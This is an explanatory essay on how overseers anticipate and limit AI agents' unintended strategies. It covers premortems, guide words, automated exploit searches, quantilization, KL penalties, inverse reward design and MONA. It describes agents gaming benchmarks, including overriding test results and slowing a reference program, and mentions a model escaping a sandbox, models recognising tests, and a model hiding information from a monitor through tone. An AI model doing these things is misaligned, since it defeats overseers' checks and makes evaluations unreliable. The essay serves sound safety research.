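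According to Collins in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may therefore have added three useless ones. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein cites the study as finding that people who imagine an event has already happened become 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it, but the study doesn't support the word "correctly".

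Collins also describes later experiments that tested the premortem itself. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Assuming that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence might help an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that the students found more of the plan's faults.

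Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing that. They gave 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Experts who didn't know which technique each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at foreseeing the surprises that had hit the real project behind the scenario. This is better evidence than the 30% figure, although there can have been only about 20 teams.

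One of Klein's examples suggests that a premortem is best at bringing out what people in the room already know but haven't said. A military project was developing algorithms for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers, it turned out, had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. A premortem may similarly help a colleague who once thought "it could just phone all day" and felt silly saying so. It takes a team an hour or two, but it can't be relied on to produce a strategy that nobody present has thought of.

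### Looking for the assumptions themselves

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND for the US Army, starts by identifying a plan's assumptions. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail while the plan is in use. For each one, they choose a signpost that would warn them it may be failing, an action that helps keep it true, and a hedge in case it fails anyway.

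The sofa shop assumes that nobody keeps asking for a refund after a few refusals. The assumption is load-bearing because the shop has limited staff to answer requests, and vulnerable because each request costs an agent only 5 cents. A customer who asks more than ten times in a day would be a signpost that the assumption may be failing. Charging $1 per request would help keep it true, and a plan for closing the chat queue would be a hedge in case it fails.

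Assumptions about what an agent will bother to try are hard to list because they show up in a plan only as missing rules, so planners can't find them by asking why each part of the plan is there. The people who know a task best may also be the worst at noticing what is missing. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that the experts who write test tasks are the least likely to state their assumptions, because they take so much context for granted. An overseer might therefore do better to show her specification to someone who has never done the job.

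A language model can also do some of this work. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, describe a system called CREED that reads a piece of code and lists what its developer seems to have believed. It then evaluates whether each belief is reasonable and when it would be false. In one of their tests, a website's sign-in function returned the same error for an unknown email address as for a wrong password, which should stop outsiders from finding out who has an account. CREED inferred that the developer believed this, then identified an extra calculation that the function does only when the account exists. The calculation takes time, so the length of the delay can reveal whether an address has an account. A person signing in would hardly notice the delay, but a program could time thousands of addresses.

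Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 recent security flaws, and it correctly explained 39. It also produced about 308 reports, or 7.9 for every flaw it explained, and someone would have to read them. Some of the extra reports may describe real problems, so the number of false alarms is probably lower than these figures suggest. The tests covered only code, and instructions to an agent may give a model less information than code does.

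### Guide words for a restaurant booking

Chemical engineers have a more mechanical way of widening a list. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, a team goes through the design of a plant one section at a time. They combine each important quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a short list of guide words, so nobody has to think of a failure before asking about it. For example, they combine "more" with "flow" and ask what could cause too much flow in a pipe, what would happen then and what would prevent it.

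The same words apply to instructions. Suppose an overseer tells her agent on Tuesday morning to get her a table for two at eight on Friday at a restaurant that is fully booked.

| Guide word | What the agent might do | What the overseer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Find no table and say nothing until Friday evening | It would tell her in time to make other plans |
| More | Phone the restaurant ten thousand times | Anyone gives up after a few refusals |
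| Less | Book for one, expecting the staff to add a chair | The booking would match the party |
| As well as | Book tables at twelve other restaurants, just in case | One dinner means one booking |
| Part of | Reserve a table but not pay the deposit that holds it | Booking a table includes keeping it |
| Reverse | Create a cancellation by phoning another guest and posing as the restaurant | It would wait for a cancellation |
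| Other than | Say that she is a food critic | It would tell the truth about her |
| Early | Check the booking page every second and take any table before a person can | Other customers would have a fair chance |
| Late | Cancel the twelve spare tables at five to eight | It would give up tables she doesn't need in good time |

An agent making one call every 30 seconds could make ten thousand calls in about three and a half days.

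Only the guide words "more" and "early" clearly reveal assumptions about effort. A person could call repeatedly or watch a booking page, but would soon tire of it. Booking twelve spare tables might take half an hour, and some people do book more tables than they need. Posing as the restaurant takes a single phone call, so there the overseer was relying on honesty. Guide words are useful partly because the overseer doesn't need to know which kind of assumption she has made.

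Guide words might even have revealed the boat's behavior in the lagoon. If the boat's designers had listed the number of times it hits each target, the guide word "more" would have led them to ask what happens when it hits the same target again. But that quantity is easy to pick in hindsight, and a team that left it off its list could have gone through every guide word without thinking of the lagoon.

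The review takes longer as the specification grows. Nine guide words and six quantities (calls, bookings, timing, money, identity and people contacted) make 54 questions, which would take nearly two hours at two minutes each. A hundred pages of airline policy would take weeks. HAZOP's reputation also comes from its use in chemical plants, where a pipe can go wrong in far fewer ways than an agent that can make phone calls.

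### Absurd offers for coffee beans

Guide words exaggerate or reverse things that people have already listed, but some strategies are unlike anything on the list. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft generated strategies that most human testers would think too silly to try.

In the experiments, one agent sells ten coffee beans that it values at $4 each. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefits both. They bargain for up to five turns. A seller that accepts less than $4 a bean would have done better to make no deal.

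When the researchers asked language models directly for hostile bargaining tactics, they got textbook ones, such as opening with an extreme price or appealing to authority. So they gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked for about a dozen tactics inspired by each, for a total of roughly 30,000. An article on the mathematics of neural networks led to a buyer that claims its wallet has a "vanishing gradient problem" and can't pay more than $3 per bean. An article on Aboriginal Australians, which mentions rising seas that cut off populations, led to a buyer that offers $5 as a "rescue boat" for a seller stranded without cash.

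GPT-5 played both buyer and seller in 1,000 rounds without tactics and never sold at a loss. Against buyers using the generated tactics, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the small open model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. If GPT-5's true rate without tactics were also 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 rounds would be less than 1%, so the tactics almost certainly made a difference.

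It is less clear that the strategies worked because they were absurd. Huang and colleagues report that the sellers resisted familiar kinds of pressure, but they don't give a loss rate for it. A fairer comparison would have tested the sellers against thousands of ordinary hard bargainers. The explanation offered is that people decide what counts as a threat when they train and test models, so models learn to resist whatever works on people. This is plausible but untested. People also sometimes try ridiculous stories. Wall Street Journal journalists, for example, got free snacks from an AI running a vending machine by telling it the snacks were for a company event.

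The seller was the victim in these experiments, but the buyer is also an agent. Someone who tells an agent to buy coffee cheaply probably won't think to forbid it from inventing an international treaty on bean prices, another tactic the model came up with. She could use the same method and ask a model how an agent might exploit her specification, giving it a different article as inspiration each time. Most of the answers would be useless, and she couldn't read 30,000 of them, so she would need to test them automatically.

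### Rewarding an agent for unwelcome results

Programmers have long tested software on huge numbers of inputs. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of generated inputs and checks for crashes. In property-based testing, which QuickCheck popularised from 2000, the programmer states something that should always be true, and the tool searches for an input that makes it false. It then trims that input to a small one that still fails, so that a person can see what went wrong. These methods can find inputs that nobody thought of, but they only test properties that someone has specified. For example, if the only property tested is that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, the tool would find nothing wrong with a program that always returns an empty list.

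An overseer can do something similar with a specification. She gives it to a capable agent before deployment and rewards the agent for results that score highly and that she rejects. Let R(s) be the score of strategy s, and let A(s) be 1 if overseers accept the strategy and 0 if they don't. The agent's reward is then

R(s) × (1 − A(s)).

A strategy earns no reward if it fails or if it is a welcome surprise, like AlphaGo's move 37. The overseer no longer has to imagine a strategy in advance, but she still has to understand it and judge it when she sees it.

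Several teams tried versions of this in 2026 on benchmarks and training tasks, mostly by telling a model to cheat rather than training it to. One was Zhong and colleagues' audit of command-line tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models attack bug-fixing tasks with known correct fixes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system called BenchJack that reads a whole benchmark and writes a program to cheat on it. In their audit, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues looked for defects of any kind, including unclear instructions and tests that reject correct work.

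| Audit | What it examined | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 command-line tasks | 16% of tasks open to cheating | None in the 49 tasks they checked by hand |
| Rajan | 49 bug-fixing tasks | 22% open to cheating by one model, 58% by a stronger one | 31% of apparent exploits were the correct fix if the attacker hadn't seen part of it, 4% if it had |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | 219 flaws; near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks without solving a task | A high score confirmed each working exploit, but some flaws may be harmless alone |
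| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | Major defects in 26% of tasks | Of 56 major findings, 9% were wrong and 18% only partly right |

The yields are high, but they depend on the attacker as well as the tasks. Rajan ran the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the same instructions. It found weaknesses in 28, 29 and 28 tasks, and the three runs together covered 35 different tasks. An overseer who stopped after one run would therefore have missed at least six vulnerable tasks.

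BenchJack exploited some of these gaps with little work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, runs its tests in the same environment as the code the agent submits. The test software automatically loads any file with a certain name, so BenchJack submitted a nine-line file with that name that changed every test result to a pass. Sharing the environment left nearly all 500 tasks open to this exploit.

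Other gaps are specific to one task but can be exploited in several ways, so blocking one way leaves the rest open. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some agents replaced the program that lists the available sizes with a script that prints the three expected lines. Others installed empty packages with the right names or started a dummy process that looked like the real one.

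### Sorting exploits from honest work

An attacker that is supposed to cheat may solve the task by accident. In Rajan's runs without a hint about the correct fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests were essentially that fix. The model had labeled one of them a "minimal true fix". Small bugs often have only one short solution, so the easiest way to pass the tests is to repair the bug.

Different behaviour isn't always bad either. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the training data of a public coding agent. All had passed their tests, but 169 (19%) behaved differently from the correct fix in a situation that the bug report described. A model that reviewed those 169 judged only 60 to be wrong. Most of the rest differed in harmless ways, such as the order or format of their output. An overseer who treated every difference as an exploit would have raised nearly two false or doubtful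 alarms for each real one.

Most tasks outside software have no known correct answer to compare with, so someone has to judge the results, and judging them can take longer than finding them. Zhong and colleagues collected 4,848 runs that passed. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed 808 hours to review them. They instead used a language model, which judged that 75% were cheating. Checking 49 tasks by hand turned up no mistakes, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 6%.

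The search itself can be cheap. Rajan's main checks on the bug-fixing tasks cost $14.36 in model use, plus a few hours of computing. Ten minutes of a premortem with six people would cost more. But the low price depends on having tasks that a computer can run and reset. To run the same search on an agent that phones restaurants, an overseer would first have to build a convincing simulation of a restaurant.

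### Repairs that reject honest solutions

Once a search has found a gap, an overseer will want to close it without forbidding legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three models. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the checking code to block it, and a solver confirms that the task can still be done honestly before the hacker tries again.

On KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast programs for graphics chips, this process reduced a stronger model's success at cheating from 76% to 0%. At first it also reduced honest success to 0%. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with one reference solution, which didn't use the standard method of submitting such a program, so when the fixer blocked that method, the problem went undetected. Another round of changes relaxed the rules, and honest solutions passed again while the exploits still failed.

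The results on Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, were more mixed. The stronger model's success at cheating fell from 39% to 17%, but its honest success also fell, from 76% to 65%. Eight exploits that people had suggested still worked in 39% of attempts, down from 50%. The attacker had an advantage because it had been told how to carry those out, but Zhong and colleagues also think that some of the human ideas required creative leaps that agents still miss. It therefore makes sense to give the hacker any ideas that a premortem or a set of guide words produces.

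A model's repairs need checking too. In Rajan's audit, 62% of the new tests that a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct fix. An overseer who has a correct fix can automatically discard any test that rejects it.

Some gaps can't be repaired one at a time. When Wang, Li and colleagues patched benchmarks against BenchJack's exploits, the original exploits almost always stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. In four well-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero in two of them. Patches didn't help much when the agent and the checker shared an environment, because the agent could always interfere with the checker in some other way.

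### Estimating what the search has missed

Suppose the search has gone on for a week and now turns up mostly familiar tricks. The overseer would like to know how many others remain. The Good–Turing rule gives a partial answer. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The rule estimates the chance that the next find will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

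chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (total finds).

Suppose an agent searches for ways to exploit the restaurant instructions, and the overseer rejects 200 of its successful results. She sorts them into 25 kinds. Constant phoning accounts for 80, other kinds appear several times each, and 12 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next rejected result will be of a new kind is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

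This works because any one of the 200 finds can be taken out of the pile and treated as the next to arrive. It would be new only if nothing else in the pile were of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200. She learns little about what remains from kinds that have turned up many times, but those that have turned up once suggest that there are more rare ones to come.

If each find has a 6% chance of being a new kind and the agent makes 50 more in the same way, the chance that at least one is new is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. If she had 2,000 finds and only four kinds seen once, the chance that the next find is new would be 0.2%, and the chance of at least one new kind in the next 50 would be about 10%. Unlike the method for forecasting rare behaviours, this estimate doesn't require her to describe what she is looking for.

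In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the rule to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species and each test input as a caught animal. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing program, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and had seen 447 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or about one new path every minute and a half. After another 12 hours, the rate had fallen to about one every 15 minutes. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and since a crash would count as a new species, the chance of a new path is also an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

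The estimate can be rough when there are few finds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes a guarantee on its error for N independent finds. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N).

The error bound is 36 percentage points for 200 finds, which is too large to be useful when the estimate is 6%. For 20,000 finds it is 3.6 points. The actual error is usually smaller, because the bound has to hold in the worst case.

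The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. If the overseer counts posing as a food critic and posing as a travel writer separately, more kinds will have turned up only once and the estimate will rise. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in data from sensors that people wore during exercise and everyday activities. Sorting the data by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement made 78, and the share of the data in poorly covered categories rose. Automatic sorting has the same problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups statements by the words they share, and notes that this puts paraphrases in separate groups, which inflates the estimate. An overseer could sensibly count two finds as the same kind if one fix would block both.

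The rule doesn't measure harm. The unseen 6% might consist of slightly rude phone calls or include posing as the police.

### When the deployed agent searches differently

The Good–Turing rule assumes that the next discovery comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Böhme notes that his estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. An overseer who tests one agent and deploys another therefore has no such estimate for the deployed agent.

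Suppose the test agent gives up on an idea after ten minutes, the deployed agent keeps going for eight hours, and 30% of the strategies the deployed agent finds are of kinds that take at least an hour to discover. The chance that the next strategy it finds will be new to the overseer is then at least 30%. More testing with the test agent won't reveal this, because as that agent repeats the same strategies, the overseer's estimate of this chance will fall from 6% towards zero. The overseer will grow more confident even though the real risk hasn't changed.

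The strategies an agent finds also depend on what it can see. KernelBench scores a program by dividing a reference program's running time by the program's own. In one task, an agent slowed down the reference instead of speeding up its own program, and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents that could read the checking code found this trick twice, while agents that couldn't read it never found it in 49 attempts. An estimate based on those 49 attempts would not have revealed the trick, but an engineer who applied the guide word "more" to the reference program's running time might have found it.

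Even a single agent can change its search as it learns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. A fuzzer that builds on its successes becomes more likely to find a given error over time, so earlier results can understate what it will find later. Something similar happened with the image-processing program in Böhme's earlier work. After ten minutes, a related forecasting method predicted that the fuzzer would have run 72% of the program's code five minutes later, but it had run 83%. Repairs also change the search, since an agent that can no longer use its favourite trick will spend its time on others. The overseer should therefore start a new count after each repair.

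She can measure part of the mismatch by having older models search first, then counting how many of the strategies the newest model finds are new to her. If the newest model finds 100 strategies and 30 belong to kinds the older models missed, she has some idea of what to expect from the next model. Zhong and colleagues expect models of the same generation to find similar exploits because their training and abilities are similar. If so, the test agent should be at least as new as the one she plans to deploy, and should have as much time and information.

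### Tests built from incidents

After its long-running model broke out of a sandbox, OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It recommends starting with limited access, watching closely and being ready to pause. It also turns failures into new tests. OpenAI says that improving a model's results on these tests made it behave more safely in real use, but doesn't say by how much.

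If a test is built from an incident rather than imagined, nobody can object that no agent would bother with the strategy, because an agent has already used it. The disadvantage is that the incident has to happen first. Limited access makes the first incident more likely to happen where staff can notice it and undo the damage.

OpenAI warns that its model didn't always repeat its misconduct in replays of an incident, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. If a model misbehaves in one in five replays, an overseer needs 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the misconduct at least once. One replay without misconduct is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

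Records of incidents can also solve part of the problem with Good–Turing estimates, because they come from the deployed agent's own search. If a company has logged 60 incidents with one model, and 15 of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 25%. This estimate is based only on incidents that someone noticed, so it misses strategies that are hard to notice. Each new model also needs a new count.

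Models that recognise tests make all such results harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes worked out which benchmark a question came from. If a model would cheat in 10% of real sessions, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it will cheat in only 1% of tests. Tests built from well-known incidents may be especially easy to recognise, because later models' training data can include accounts of the incidents.

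Recognising a test matters less for an agent that has been told to look for exploits. It already knows it is being tested and its job is to cheat, so that knowledge shouldn't stop it unless it deliberately holds back. Its search shows whether a capable agent can find an unacceptable strategy (F in F × U), but not how often the deployed agent would use that strategy (U). To estimate U, the overseer has to watch the deployed agent do work it believes is real.

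## Limiting agents to strategies overseers would consider

A search before deployment never finds every strategy an agent might try, and nobody can write a specific rule against the ones it misses. An overseer can instead make the agent wary of any strategy she is unlikely to have considered, without needing to know what those strategies are. But the agent will also pass up good strategies she wouldn't have considered.

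### The best hundredth of what people would do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a typical person, would choose each strategy. The agent ranks the strategies by score, keeps the best-scoring part of the distribution up to a total probability of q, and picks at random from that part. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises its score. If q is 1, the agent imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best-scoring strategy that anyone would ever use.

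Suppose people who had to get a table at the fully booked restaurant would behave roughly like this:

| Strategy | People who would choose it | Chance of getting a table |
|---|---|---|
| Phone ten thousand times | 1 in a million | 90% |
| Phone each afternoon, when most guests cancel | 2% | 40% |
| Join the waiting list | 38% | 10% |
| Phone once | 60% | 2% |

With q = 0.01, the agent keeps the top 1% of this distribution, which consists of the one person in a million who would phone ten thousand times and about half of those who would phone each afternoon. It therefore phones ten thousand times with probability 1 in 10,000, and otherwise phones each afternoon. Its chance of getting a table is about 40%, compared with about 6% for a typical person. A maximiser would have a 90% chance, but it would always phone ten thousand times.

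Taylor's bound on harm follows from how the agent picks. Let D(s) be the probability of strategy s in the base distribution and Q(s) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The strategies that the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It drops the rest, and may keep only part of the strategy at the boundary. For every strategy, then,

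Q(s) ≤ D(s) / q.

Now let h(s) be the harm that s does and the score ignores, where h(s) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(s) and adding up over all strategies gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution. If ten thousand calls cost the restaurant $5,000 in staff time and the other strategies cost it nothing, the average harm is half a cent for a typical person, 50 cents for the quantilizer and $5,000 for the maximiser.

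Quantilization works without anyone knowing h(s), so it is well suited to strategies overseers haven't considered. It handles effort especially well. If people find a strategy too tedious, its base probability is tiny, and the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is small too. This makes the overseer's assumption about effort nearly true of the agent.

Taylor also proved that no other agent scores higher on average under the same limit on how much more likely any strategy can become. An agent that exceeds the limit for some strategy loses the guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that one strategy. An overseer can get the same bound by drawing 100 strategies from the base distribution and using the one that scores best, since the chance that a given strategy is among the 100 is at most 100 times its base probability.

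The bound is less protective when people sometimes do the harmful thing themselves. If 1 person in 100 would pose as a food critic, and doing so worked better than anything else, the agent with q = 0.01 would pose as a food critic every time. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster under the base distribution could rise to 1 in 10.

It also covers only a single choice. If the agent picks afresh at each of five steps, a particular sequence of steps can become 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions in environments with finitely many states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. That would cover a simple board game, but an agent with a web browser faces far too many states to list.

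Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained the quantilizers on the best-scoring human games and compared them with agents that maximised the faulty reward and agents that imitated all the human games.

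The maximisers gamed the reward in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than them by the designer's real standard. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Of the three games, Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball.

The guarantee assumes that a strategy's true value can be far below its score but not far above it. Carey shows that if hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds the practical condition that people must put everything important into either the score or their own behaviour. They can forget to penalise a mistake in the score, as long as they rarely make it themselves.

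### When the model of people is only a guess

An overseer rarely has the true base distribution. She has a model that has learned from records of what people did, and this causes trouble for quantilizers and for a related method that language-model developers commonly use. They train a model by reinforcement learning but subtract a penalty for departing from a base model, which has learned to predict human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

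KL = Σ π(s) × ln(π(s) / D(s)),

where π(s) is the trained agent's probability of choosing s and D(s) is the base model's. If the agent always does something to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 20,000, the penalty is ln 20,000, or about 9.9 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If the base model gives it a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite, so an agent with a limited budget can never do it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never departs by more than ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

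*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why limiting an agent to what people would do can fail. A careful predictor gives a small probability to many acts that people haven't done, because their not having done them yet doesn't prove they never would. The agent's penalty depends on that predicted probability, not on what people would really do. If the penalty is capped at 10 nats, the agent can take an act that the model puts at 1 in 20,000, even if no person would ever do it.

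The problem is worst in situations that have never come up before. Suppose a predictor has learned from thousands of restaurant bookings by a careful assistant, and one day the restaurant's phone line plays an unfamiliar tone. One hypothesis is that the assistant carries on as usual, and another is that the assistant behaves normally until the tone and then phones without stopping. Both fit every past booking, so no amount of past data could have favoured either, and the predictor can prefer the first only because it is simpler. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, an ideal predictor assigns it about a millionth of the probability, and an agent can switch to constant phoning while diverging from the predictor by about 14 nats.

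The agent incurs most of this penalty only once. After enough constant phoning, the predictor assigns high probability to the second hypothesis and predicts more constant phoning, so continuing adds almost no penalty.

Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, after any event that has not happened before, an agent can behave in a way that earns a nearly perfect score within a limited total penalty. The limit depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the scoring rule, and not on how long the behaviour continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and their number falls extremely slowly.

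The proof concerns an idealised predictor that no computer could run, so the paper also reports an experiment with a real one. The language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward every time. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used most of it moving towards silence and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

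A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The experiment shows that a small budget can allow behaviour that people would hardly ever choose. A silent teacher is a mild failure, though, and the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would wait for a new event before changing its behaviour.

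Tightening the penalty can make a model perform worse. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that when researchers penalised a language model late in training for departing from its original base model, its performance quickly declined. They instead used the best version so far as the reference. This can keep training stable, but if developers keep moving the reference, many small steps can take a model far from anything a person would do.

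As a replacement, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic model of people. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three hypotheses remain about how an assistant would respond to the unfamiliar tone:

| | Phone once | Join the waiting list | Phone all day |
|---|---|---|---|
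| Hypothesis 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Lowest | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The lowest figures add up to 80%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the pessimistic model asks a person for help instead of acting. Phoning all day has a probability of zero because one plausible hypothesis rules it out, so an agent with any finite budget can't do it.

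If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic model never overestimates how likely she is to do something. Therefore, an agent that stays within its budget relative to the model also stays within it relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues state the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent may have to ask often at first, though there is a proof that the imitator's chance of asking falls towards zero over time. The more serious problem is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so the proposal remains theoretical. Comparing several trained models might be a start, but only if they disagree in the situations where the agent should ask.

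### A robot that has never seen lava

The methods above are based on what people do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead starts from the reward the designer wrote and treats it as evidence of what she wants.

In one example, Alice is designing a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages crossing grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward gives it an arbitrary value or none, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight into it.

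Their robot instead asks which true goals would have led Alice to write this reward for the places she had in mind. There was no lava in those places. A reward that gave lava −100 points would have produced the same behaviour there as one that gave it 0 or +10, so Alice's choice tells the robot nothing about lava. In symbols, the robot assumes that

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

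where β measures how good the robot thinks Alice is at writing rewards. It then uses Bayes' rule to work back to the true goal.

The robot knows it is uncertain what lava is worth, so it plans for the worst case. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the way round takes 10 steps. If lava might be worth −100 points, the robot could lose 106 points on the direct route but would lose only 10 on the way round, so it goes round.

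In simulated worlds where 5% of the ground was lava, this robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors could tell the types of ground apart. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target. Even then, it did better than a robot that took the reward literally.

The method works best when the designer failed to foresee something about the world, and helps less when she overlooked an action that was available all along. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite OpenAI's racing boat as an example of the failures they want to prevent, but the lagoon where the boat circled was part of the game it was trained on. The method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in training, so a boat using it would treat the fact that the reward favoured circling as evidence that its designers wanted circling.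 *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption.

The agent might do better if it assumed that its designers were picturing a human player. It could then infer that they rewarded points because people who score points usually finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan to model designers who make systematic mistakes, and forgetting how widely a machine will search for strategies seems like a good mistake to include.

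They also acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". They expect it will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of always avoiding them.

### Rewarding steps that make sense in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early action for what it makes possible later, even if nobody understands the connection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, ordinary training favours the action that leads to the highest total of

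rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. MONA favours the action with the highest

rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where approval is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look promising to the overseer. She doesn't have to recognise a bad plan. A step towards a plan she can't follow simply earns no extra approval.

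Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

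In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

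The third was a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. The camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so the agent could score more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both in, as long as this took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

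The overseer has to base approval on a prediction of an action's results. Experts, debates or forecasts can inform that prediction, but the action's actual outcome cannot. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and checking the result, the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy.

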